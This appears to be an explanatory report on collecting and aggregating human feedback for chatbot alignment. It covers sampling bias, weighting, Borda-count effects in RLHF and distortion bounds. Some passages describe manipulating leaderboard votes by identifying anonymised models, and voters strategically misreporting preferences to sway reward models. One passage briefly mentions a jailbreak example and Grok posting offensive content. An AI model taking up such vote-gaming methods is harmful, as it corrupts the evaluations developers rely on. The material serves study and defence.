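Unhappy users may be more vocal than happy ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat, found extremely negative wording in about 0.2% of turns and extremely positive wording in about 0.03%. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produced far less data than this analysis of users' wording.

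In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1). People who had left no feedback most often said they didn't know they could.

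The survey probably attracted people who were unusually keen to vote. The researchers recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, and over three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Of those who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with one dislike per 600 conversations, or with the heart that Meta's users gave to about one message in a thousand, even allowing for differences between the products. Cooper and Zafiroglu say their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users.

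### Who supplies most of the labels

A few annotators often give most of the labels. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled Icelandic blog comments. The mean was 113.7 labels per person but the median was 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most 12% of the labels. Most of the annotators came from Facebook groups where the researchers had advertised the benefits of training models to detect hate speech. People who worry about hate speech were presumably more likely to respond.

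Paid annotators also contribute unequal amounts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of preferences from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, but one completed 249. If every conversation counts equally, that person has almost ten times as much influence as the median annotator, and any unusual tastes they have won't average out across their conversations.

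The choice of annotator supplier also affects whose opinions a developer collects. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that annotators from two online marketplaces, Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, differed considerably in age, politics and education. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the annotators for Anthropic's 2022 assistant all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and about 80% were 45 or younger. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says it works with "several data work platforms", which doesn't identify the annotators.

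### Organised groups and open invitations

When few people vote, a small organised group can outnumber them. In Hong and colleagues' sample, a group of 66 people clicking dislike once each would have more than doubled the number of dislikes. Online polls have long had this problem. In 2009, users of the message board 4chan wrote programs to vote in *Time* magazine's poll on the world's most influential people, and the board's founder, Christopher Poole, came first.

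LMArena hides the two models' names until after the vote, which makes it harder to vote for a favourite. But in 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their simulation of the site, about a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences. Another possible defence is to count only agreement between people who usually disagree, since members of an organised group mostly agree.

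An open invitation can also attract an unusual crowd even when nobody cheats. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, asked users of his social network X to post "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" for use in training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) also found Holocaust denial in the replies.

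The request is well documented, but neither report shows that xAI trained Grok on the replies. Grok praised Hitler in posts on X the following month, but only after xAI had changed Grok's written instructions, so those posts aren't evidence that the replies influenced the model.

To respond to Musk's request, people had to use X, see the request, and believe they knew a fact that was considered politically incorrect. Someone who thought standard reference works were broadly right had little to add. But a representative crowd wouldn't have solved the problem, because Musk was asking for facts. xAI would need to check each claim, since giving more weight to replies from older people or Democrats wouldn't correct a false claim, such as that secondhand smoke is harmless.

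### Correcting the mix of voters

Pollsters often have samples that don't match the population. A common correction is post-stratification, which sorts people into groups and gives each person the weight

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose that 1,000 people vote on whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, although the groups are equally large in the population. If 70% of A and 20% of B approve, then

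raw approval = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

Each person in A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each person in B gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Each group now determines half of the result:

weighted approval = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

A majority for the answer has become a majority against it, although nobody changed their vote.

The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on only 200 people. Survey researchers often estimate the loss with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

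effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,562.5, or 640. The 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 640 votes from a representative sample. The margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points, so 45% is still clearly below half. With only 100 votes in the same proportions, the margin would be about 12 points, and the developer couldn't tell which side had the majority.

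The loss is much larger when a group is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 voters belonged to B, each of those 20 would need a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would fall to about 78.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) ranked 28 chatbots using post-stratification. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom, estimated how each age, ethnic and political group differed from the average, and combined the results using census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 within an ethnic group and 1.5 within a political group. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

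Ranks can exaggerate these differences because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference could move them several places. Petrova and colleagues criticise LMArena for relying on self-selected, anonymous voters. They work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants. Those participants are also self-selected, but Prolific knows their age and ethnicity, so researchers can correct for imbalances in these traits.

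Even a large project can have few votes from some groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed 15 of the models in the same project's data and counted 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group but only 1,392 from the smallest. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so an even spread would give about 136 votes per pair from the largest group and 13 from the smallest. Post-stratification would give the smallest group's votes the right total weight, but there would still be too few to measure its preferences reliably.

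### Does weighting improve a trained model?

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested whether the pollsters' method also helps when the votes are training data. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) makes extra copies of labels from underrepresented groups. If each post has six labels from group A and three from group B, but the groups are equally common in the population, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Only their ratio matters, so the researchers scale them to 1 and 2 and include each B label twice.

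They tested this with simulated annotators. Starting from 3,000 real tweets, they used 12 people's labels for each to estimate the probability that someone would call it offensive. They then invented two equally common types of people. Type A was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and type B was more likely, by the same margin of between 5 and 30 percentage points. They trained a language model called RoBERTa on four sets of simulated labels:

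| Training set | Labels per tweet from A | Labels per tweet from B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

As the difference between the types grew, the model's predicted probabilities with the unbalanced sets moved further from the true share of people who would object. With PAIR, they were about as accurate as with the representative set. But the F1 scores for yes-or-no predictions barely differed between the four sets. Correcting the mix changes a yes-or-no prediction only if it moves a tweet across the cutoff, as in the example where approval falls from 60% to 45%, so a fall from 90% to 75% would not change it.

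The researchers repeated the test for hate speech, which was rarer. PAIR didn't improve the results across all tweets, but it did help with ambiguous ones, which 40% to 60% of the original annotators had labeled as hate speech. The choice of annotators matters most for these tweets.

The simulation makes weighting look easier than it usually is. Eckman and colleagues knew each annotator's type, and type accounted for all the systematic differences between annotators. They point out that in practice, weighting reduces bias only if the traits used for the weights are related to the labels. Copying labels also adds no new information, so if the three type B annotators happen to be unusual, the model is trained on their unusual answers twice.

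### What PRISM reveals about the choice of raters

Few preference datasets record enough about their annotators for a developer to calculate such weights. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the South African example and the inconsistent scores for "Hello", is an exception. Its 1,500 participants, recruited from 75 countries through Prolific, described their background and values, then held about six conversations with chatbots. In two they could discuss anything, in two they chose a topic important to them, and in two they chose one that was controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" (recorded as 1) to "Perfect" (recorded as 100). Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

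For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues aimed for samples of 300 people in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For other countries, they set quotas so that Prolific's largest national groups wouldn't dominate. The participants are varied, but they all spoke English and the sample as a whole still leans White, Western and educated, so it doesn't represent the world's population.

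The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot.

The researchers then tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew a small group from the US sample, let it choose the model with the highest average rating, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

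A group of 100 White people seemed to choose slightly better models for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100, but its choices were worse for people who weren't White. This is probably because White people are the majority in the sample, so 100 of them can identify the majority's favourite more reliably than a mixed group of the same size. A developer who looked only at the average rating would conclude that excluding minorities had improved the result.

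No choice of raters could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when shown with up to three others.

### A panel chosen by lottery

Some governments choose the members of citizens' assemblies by lot, a method called sortition. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used sortition to choose a panel from the annotators in PRISM. The panel was meant to resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The quotas allowed each category to differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target, so a category with 20% of US adults needed between 27 and 31 of the panel's 145 places. No larger group from the pool of 1,394 people satisfied all the quotas.

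Many different panels of 145 would meet the quotas, so a lottery picks one. The researchers set the odds to maximize the lowest chance of selection that any person has, then the second lowest, and so on. People with the same seven traits have equal chances.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. The hard scheme draws one panel and trains only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. The soft scheme keeps all 57,750 comparisons but weights each person by their chance of selection, so someone with a 30% chance counts three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Both schemes give people an equal voice however many comparisons they made, by first averaging the training loss over each person's comparisons:

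total loss = Σ w_i × (person i's average loss) / Σ w_i

In the hard scheme, person i's weight, w_i, is 1 if they are on the panel and 0 otherwise. In the soft scheme, w_i is their chance of selection. If two people have equal weights but one made 100 comparisons and the other made 10, each of the first person's comparisons counts a tenth as much as each of the second person's.

The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama model under each scheme and compared them with versions trained on all of PRISM and on 230 people from PRISM's own US sample. They judged the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers. The hard scheme ranked first, followed by PRISM's US sample, the soft scheme and the full dataset. With the largest Llama model, the hard scheme beat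 the full dataset in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft scheme beat it in 52.0%.

The hard scheme's lead over the soft scheme calls for caution, because representativeness alone can't explain it. Both schemes aim for the same demographic mix, since the soft scheme minimises what the hard scheme would minimise on average over many lotteries. The panel drawn may have been a lucky one, or the smaller dataset may have had a different effect on training. Every version received the same number of training steps, so the hard scheme used each comparison about 20 times on average, compared with twice for the full dataset. Sana and colleagues tested the second explanation by training the hard-scheme and US-sample versions for fewer steps, so that they changed about as much as the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. But the main comparison doesn't include a model trained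 on 145 people drawn without quotas, which would help separate the effect of the quotas from that of a small panel.

The soft scheme's small advantage over training on the full dataset also has two possible causes, the demographic weights and the equal voice it gave people. Testing a version with equal voices but no demographic weights could show how much the weights added.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The researchers drew on other countries because there weren't enough suitable Americans, so someone in Poland could fill a place meant to represent American Catholics. This substitution assumes that people with the same religion, age and education would give similar answers wherever they live, but Kirk and colleagues found that preferences for models varied by country and region.

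### What demographic weighting assumes

Weighting is useful only if the chosen traits predict people's judgements. If 60% of both group A and group B approved of the answer, the weights would leave the result at 60% and still reduce the effective sample from 1,000 to 640. Wang and colleagues found that demographic traits only weakly predict individual labels of offensiveness. Small differences between groups can still change a close result, but a developer has to choose the right traits. In Petrova and colleagues' study, age mattered more than politics. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs about race, which a census doesn't record, mattered more than their own race when they judged racist posts.

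A developer also has to decide which population the weights should represent. Suppose that group A makes up half of a chatbot's users, 70% of the country's adults, and 10% of the people whom the answer affects. The same votes then give different verdicts:

| Whose views the result should represent | Share in A | Share in B | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who voted | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| The country's adults | 70% | 30% | 55% |
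| The chatbot's users | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| The people the answer affects | 10% | 90% | 25% |

Users are a natural choice for questions about tone, since they read the replies, but a poor choice when the harm falls on other people. For example, a chatbot that helps landlords write eviction notices affects tenants who may never use it. An advantage of using a national population is that census data exist for it, but a chatbot with users in a hundred countries has no single national population.

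Finally, weighting assumes that the members of a group who voted are typical of those who didn't. In the example, 20% of the voters from group B approved. Suppose people in B who dislike an answer are twice as likely to vote as those who like it. Then one third of everyone in B approves, because two people dislike the answer for every one who likes it, and at double the voting rate they cast four votes for every one of approval. If the voters from A are typical, true approval is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 33.3%, or about 52%. The raw figure of 60% was too high, but it correctly showed that a majority approved, which the weighted figure of 45% did not.

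Demographic data can't reveal whether users who vote hold different opinions from those who don't. To find out, the developer would need to survey a random sample of users, including people who never click. Matching on more traits can help if those traits distinguish voters from non-voters, but it also divides the sample into smaller groups. Sana and colleagues partly avoid this division by setting a separate quota for each trait rather than for every combination. But a panel could then meet its quotas for women and for older people even if all the older people were men.

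### Equal say, expertise and a stake in the outcome

Giving everyone in the chosen population equal weight is appropriate when the goal is to learn what that population thinks. It is also the obvious default when people have an equal claim to decide, and a developer who weights their votes unequally should have to explain why.

For a factual question, such as whether two drugs interact, the weights should depend on each rater's accuracy, even if this makes the panel unrepresentative. But pharmacists' knowledge doesn't entitle them to a greater say over how much risk a chatbot should accept. A project that asks only "Is this answer acceptable?" has to apply one set of weights to both the factual question and the question of risk.

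Two arguments support giving extra weight to the people a decision affects. They may know more about its consequences, as people who receive racist abuse may recognise insults that others miss. They may also have a stronger claim to decide, because they live with the results. But affected people can also benefit from a wrong answer. A drug's manufacturer has a lot to gain or lose from what a chatbot tells patients about side effects, which is a reason to give its view less weight. Even when a group clearly deserves extra weight, someone still has to decide whether its members should count twice or ten times as much.

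In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, a method that makes developers state such choices openly. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for women, and the software fills it with matching annotators and combines their predicted votes. A forum that wants to reduce harassment might give more seats to women and Black people because they are often harassed. The juries that practitioners designed for the study changed 14% of the classifications.

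*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the idea to choosing between AI outputs. Each juror is a reward model that combines a few shared scoring functions in proportions learned from one person's choices. The jurors rank several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Adding a person requires learning only that person's proportions, which takes far less data than training a whole reward model.

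Freedman simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and found that both the jury's composition and the voting rule could substantially change the winner. A developer who leaves either choice to a software default may therefore be deciding the outcome without realising it. The annotators' values were assumptions, so the experiment can't show what people in those centuries would have chosen.

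When a jury's makeup is explicit, outsiders can challenge specific choices, such as why tenants have two seats instead of six. That is much harder when the balance depends on who happened to click a button. But the jurors' votes are still predictions of what people would say. If the dataset contains few labels from Black women, the model has to rely more on other people's labels to predict how a Black woman would vote. Reserving more seats for Black women adds more of these predictions without making them more accurate.

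## What one averaged score does to disagreement

Jury learning keeps people's predicted votes separate until a voting rule combines them. Ordinary RLHF instead fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, and that model gives an answer the same score no matter who is asking. When people disagree, the score necessarily reflects some balance between their preferences, even if the developer never chose one.

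In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people's choices depend on "hidden context", the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. Hidden context is anything that affects those choices but is missing from the model's input, such as an annotator's income or how they read the instructions.

### A voting rule nobody chose

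An answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other answers:

Borda(a) = average, over every other answer b, of P(a preferred to b)

Here P(a preferred to b) is the share of all choices between a and b that go to a, whoever makes them. By the theorem, a gets a higher reward score than b exactly when a has a higher Borda count. This assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

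The proof follows from how training moves the scores. Training settles when the upward pushes from wins and the downward pushes from losses cancel out for every answer, which happens when

average predicted win rate of a = average actual win rate of a

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with a's score, because a higher score means a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent. If each answer also counts as tying with itself, all answers face the same opponents, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

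Averaging people's rankings can pick a different winner from a majority vote. Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a health question. A is direct, B adds a caveat, and C is a clumsier version of B. Of 100 people, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins the majority vote, but B has the better average rank, 1.6 compared with 1.8 for A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
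|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (with caveat) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (clumsy caveat) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 people prefer A to both B and C. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so adding a worse copy of B makes B win. Language models often produce many rewordings of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores can then depend on how many versions of each answer happen to be in the data. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a developer then has to define how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

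Choosing B is defensible because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40 people. The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide people. Critics say this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

Developers can also change the rule without noticing. Some replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. The model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now comes first.

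Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because a single network scores every answer and adjusting one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can give the higher score to an answer that every annotator considers worse.

### Why lying can pay

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60 people who want the direct answer could claim to prefer the clumsy C to B. If they all did, B would win only 40% of its comparisons with C, its Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. Even 21 of the 60 would be enough, because they would lower B's count to 59.5%.

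Siththaranjan and colleagues take the general point from voting theory, where it is well known. How much it matters for chatbots depends on who is voting. A paid annotator usually has little stake in which answer wins and doesn't know which pairs will decide it. An organised group of users, like the one that took over *Time*'s poll, may have the motive and the coordination to vote strategically. Such votes would be hard to detect, because each one looks like an ordinary opinion about two similar answers. Park, Liu and colleagues argue in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) that training methods should allow for strategic feedback as well as sincere disagreement.

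### A small gain for many, a large loss for few

Even honest votes can lead to a poor result. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This benefits them slightly, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

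Invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose 80% of users gain 0.1 from other content and nothing from aid information, while 20% gain 1.0 from aid information and nothing from other content. The average benefits are

aid information: 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20

other content: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Aid information does more good on average, but if everyone picks the content that benefits them more, other content wins 80% of the comparisons. With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same ranking as a majority vote, so the reward model scores other content higher.

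Counting the votes differently couldn't solve this. If the 20% gained only 0.1 from aid information, its average benefit would be 0.02 and other content would be the better choice, yet the vote would still be 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit. They also found that the reward model normally does so if people's benefits vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. The college-aid example doesn't meet that condition because a few people have a very large stake in one answer.

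*The Sign Estimator* (2025) appeals to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 to justify using average benefit as the standard. The theorem applies when each person's preferences about risky options, and society's, are consistent in a standard sense, and when society treats people alike and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Under those conditions, society must rank options by the sum of people's benefits, which for a fixed population gives the same ranking as the average.

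The theorem doesn't provide a way to put one student's 1.0 and another's 0.1 on the same scale. Averaging benefit also gives people with extreme preferences a lot of power, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. A few users might get great satisfaction from seeing a rival group insulted. Ignoring the strength of preferences hurts the low-income students, but it would also limit those users' influence.

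### How inconsistent choices reveal strength

People don't always pick what benefits them more, and their inconsistency provides information that perfect choices would not. Researchers often model this inconsistency by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each person separately, replacing the difference between reward scores with β times the difference between the person's benefits from the two options. The sharpness, β, measures how closely choices follow benefits. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer errors.

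| Sharpness β | High-income students who pick other content | Low-income students who pick aid information | All choices that go to other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 99.3% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 73.1% | almost 100% | 58.5% |
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 80% |

At a sharpness of 5, aid information narrowly wins, even though 80% of users get more from other content. People who barely care choose almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out, while people who care a lot nearly always choose the same way. High-income students, who make up the 80%, split 62 to 38 for other content, which gives it a lead of 19.6 votes in every 100 cast by all users. Low-income students, the other 20%, vote almost unanimously for aid information, which gives it a lead of 19.7.

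At a sharpness of 10, high-income students more consistently choose the option they prefer, and the result follows their preference because there are more of them. Low-income students' stronger preference can't offset this, because they already choose aid information almost every time.

A developer would be unwise to rely on this signal. At a sharpness of 5, other content gets 49.93% of the votes, and it would take about two million comparisons to distinguish that reliably from a tie. The signal also disappears if errors don't depend on how much people care. If everyone clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, other content wins 74% of the comparisons. Finally, people can learn to exploit the signal. High-income students who always voted for other content would raise its share back to 80%.

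### How much benefit can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly training on comparisons can serve people on average. They define

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit achieved

A perfect result has a distortion of 1. A chatbot that always shows other content has a distortion of 0.20/0.08, or 2.5. A training method's distortion is the highest distortion it can produce for any possible group of users, assuming unlimited data, benefits between 0 and 1, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula with sharpness β.

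If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β, D(β) is about β/2. The proof uses a population much like the college applicants. A minority gains 1 from one special answer, and the majority gains a little from each of the others. The groups are sized so that every comparison comes out even, which makes the data the same whichever answer is special. With many answers, a guess will almost always miss the special one. The college-aid vote is even at a sharpness β of about 5.04, where aid information still has 2.5 times the benefit of other content. D(β) is 2.55 there, so the example comes close to the theoretical limit.

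As a realistic example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time. The sharpness is then log 99, or 4.6, and D(β) is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

### RLHF compared with Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves this best possible guarantee, but RLHF doesn't. Developers use a model of how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than one score per answer, and set up a game in which two versions of the chatbot each try to give the preferred answer. The goal of training is a version that no rival can beat more than half the time. In practice, the chatbot plays against versions of itself.

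In the health example, Nash learning picks the direct answer, A, because it beats both of the others. It would still pick A if the clumsy copy were removed. In other cases, no answer beats all the others. A might beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 60 to 40, even if each person ranks them consistently. Every answer then loses to one of the others, so Nash learning has the chatbot give each one a third of the time.

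Gölz and colleagues compared the worst-case distortion of the two methods. They assumed the usual RLHF limit on how far training can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour, and measured each method against the best chatbot within that limit.

| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on how far the chatbot can move | At most D(β)², and at least about β when β is large | D(β) |
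| With a limit | Can grow exponentially with β | D(β) |
| With a limit, and any way of choosing which answers to pair | Can be arbitrarily large | D(β) |

For example, at a sharpness of 10, D(β) is 5 and D(β)² is 25. The first row also applies to LMArena's rankings, which are based on one Bradley-Terry score per chatbot. Another chatbot on the list could therefore be several times more useful to the average visitor than the top-ranked one.

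These guarantees cover averages and worst cases, so Nash learning won't necessarily help the low-income students. When there are only two answers, it also follows the majority, and at a sharpness of 10 it would show other content. It guarantees only that the loss is at most fivefold.

The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the chatbot can give. Suppose the sharpness is 10. Almost everyone gains 1 from answer Z, 0.1 from X and nothing from Y. One person in 5,000 gains 1 from Y and nothing from X or Z. In the data, Z is a million times as common as X or Y, so people almost never compare X with Y.

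Z wins nearly every comparison. Y beats it in 0.025% of comparisons, mostly because of its few fans, and X beats it in 0.022%, so the reward model scores Y above X. This would be harmless if the chatbot could say Z, but suppose it almost never wrote Z before RLHF and the limit prevents it from starting. Training therefore favors Y over X, and the average benefit is 0.0002 instead of about 0.1, a distortion of 500.

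### A defence of RLHF

In 2026, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, argued that RLHF is a decent method for serving people on average. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one. The newer paper keeps the same measure of distortion and model of individual choices but changes two assumptions. It doesn't find an error in the earlier paper.

The new analysis makes two changes. It clips rewards, which means cutting extreme scores back to a set range, and it limits the mismatch with a bound, B. For each answer, B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how common the answer is in the comparison data and how often the chatbot wrote it before RLHF.

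Under these assumptions, and when the limit on the chatbot's movement has what Oko and colleagues call a representative strength, distortion grows in proportion to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors. Because B is a logarithm, even large mismatches have a moderate effect. A thousandfold mismatch gives a B of 6.9, and a millionfold one only doubles it to 13.8. With no mismatch, distortion grows in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

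Gölz and colleagues said that their exponential example depends on the mismatch, and left open what happens without it. The reply largely answers this in RLHF's favour. Nash learning still has the stronger guarantee, because a constant factor could mean that RLHF's distortion is several times higher.

Raters should compare answers that the chatbot being trained might write, but developers don't always arrange this. NVIDIA, for instance, trained a reward model partly on LMArena votes, which compare answers from many companies' chatbots. Even if the answers matched perfectly, that would only protect the chatbot's average performance, and it could still serve a small group badly.

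### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people or goals conflict. One version predicts an average and a variance, and another divides the scale into steps and predicts a probability for each.

They tested both on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Annotators had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the researchers trained reward models on the mixture without indicating which criterion applied to each pair. They then counted how often each model preferred the harmful reply in pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For harmless prompts, they measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two replies was more helpful.

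| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, using the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Steps, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Steps, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low end" is the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below, according to the model. Predicting a spread didn't improve safety by itself, and both new models did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers used their averages. The improvement came from judging answers by the low end. In one example, a user asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful reply had a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the refusal had the higher low end.

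Developers can also use the spread to tell when to look for a conflict in the data. In the version with an average and variance, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness, and 77% when they were all about harmlessness. That share fell to 53% when the two kinds of label were mixed.

But a cautious rule penalises any answer that people disagree about, whether they disagree because the answer is dangerous or because only some of them need it. Information about college aid could lose out in the same way as instructions for cutting down a stop sign. The version with an average and variance also can't recover how strongly people feel about two answers. It treats scores as following a bell curve, so the answer that wins most comparisons always has the higher average. Given the 80% vote, it would wrongly give other content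 the higher average benefit.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to sort people into groups with similar preferences, train a reward model for each group, and raise the lowest group reward as much as possible. Gölz and colleagues mention several methods that train separate reward models this way, including MaxMin-RLHF.

With the invented numbers, this way of protecting low-income students barely helps them. If the chatbot shows aid information in a share q of its replies, low-income students gain q on average and high-income students gain 0.1 × (1 − q). The lower of the two gains is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/11, so the chatbot would show aid information only 9% of the time. High-income students have so little to gain from either answer that they quickly become the "worst-off" group, although they need the chatbot's help least. The average benefit is 0.09,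 less than half of what aid information alone would give.

It is fairer to compare what each group gets with the best it could have had. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculate distortion separately for each group and let the chatbot give different groups different answers. Their method guarantees that, with enough data, no group's distortion exceeds D(β). The groups can overlap, so a student might belong to both a low-income group and a rural one.

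The researchers tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees. They turned some ratings into one simulated comparison per person for training, and used other ratings to measure the actual benefit. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which means it got roughly 93% of the benefit of its best fixed choice rather than 78%. The ratings let them measure benefit directly, which is rarely possible with chatbots, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than answering an open question.

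The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both in training and when the chatbot is in use. If a student's family income is unknown, this method can't determine whether the chatbot should mention the grant. The developer also needs about ten times as many comparisons in total to get results as reliable for a group with 1% of users as for one with 10%.

Fairness between people also requires more information from each person. As with HateXplain's labels, one answer per person can't distinguish two equal camps from people who don't care and pick at random. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences. However, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that methods that train the chatbot directly on people's choices can learn the best behaviour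 with full feedback from each type of user, but none that reliably does so also uses the data efficiently.

### Separate models for separate users

If the chatbot can tell users apart, it could show aid information to low-income students and other content to everyone else. The average benefit would then be 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, higher than with any single answer.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for adapting chatbots to individuals in this way. Some people want a short definition and others want a long explanation with examples, and a compromise may suit neither. Gârbacea argues that personalization can help people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off, and cites improvements of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a set of tests for personalized language models. LaMP mostly measures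 how well a model's output matches what a particular person wrote or chose, which isn't the same as how much the output helps that person.

Few users leave enough feedback to train their own reward model, so researchers usually share most of one model across users, as in Freedman's jury.

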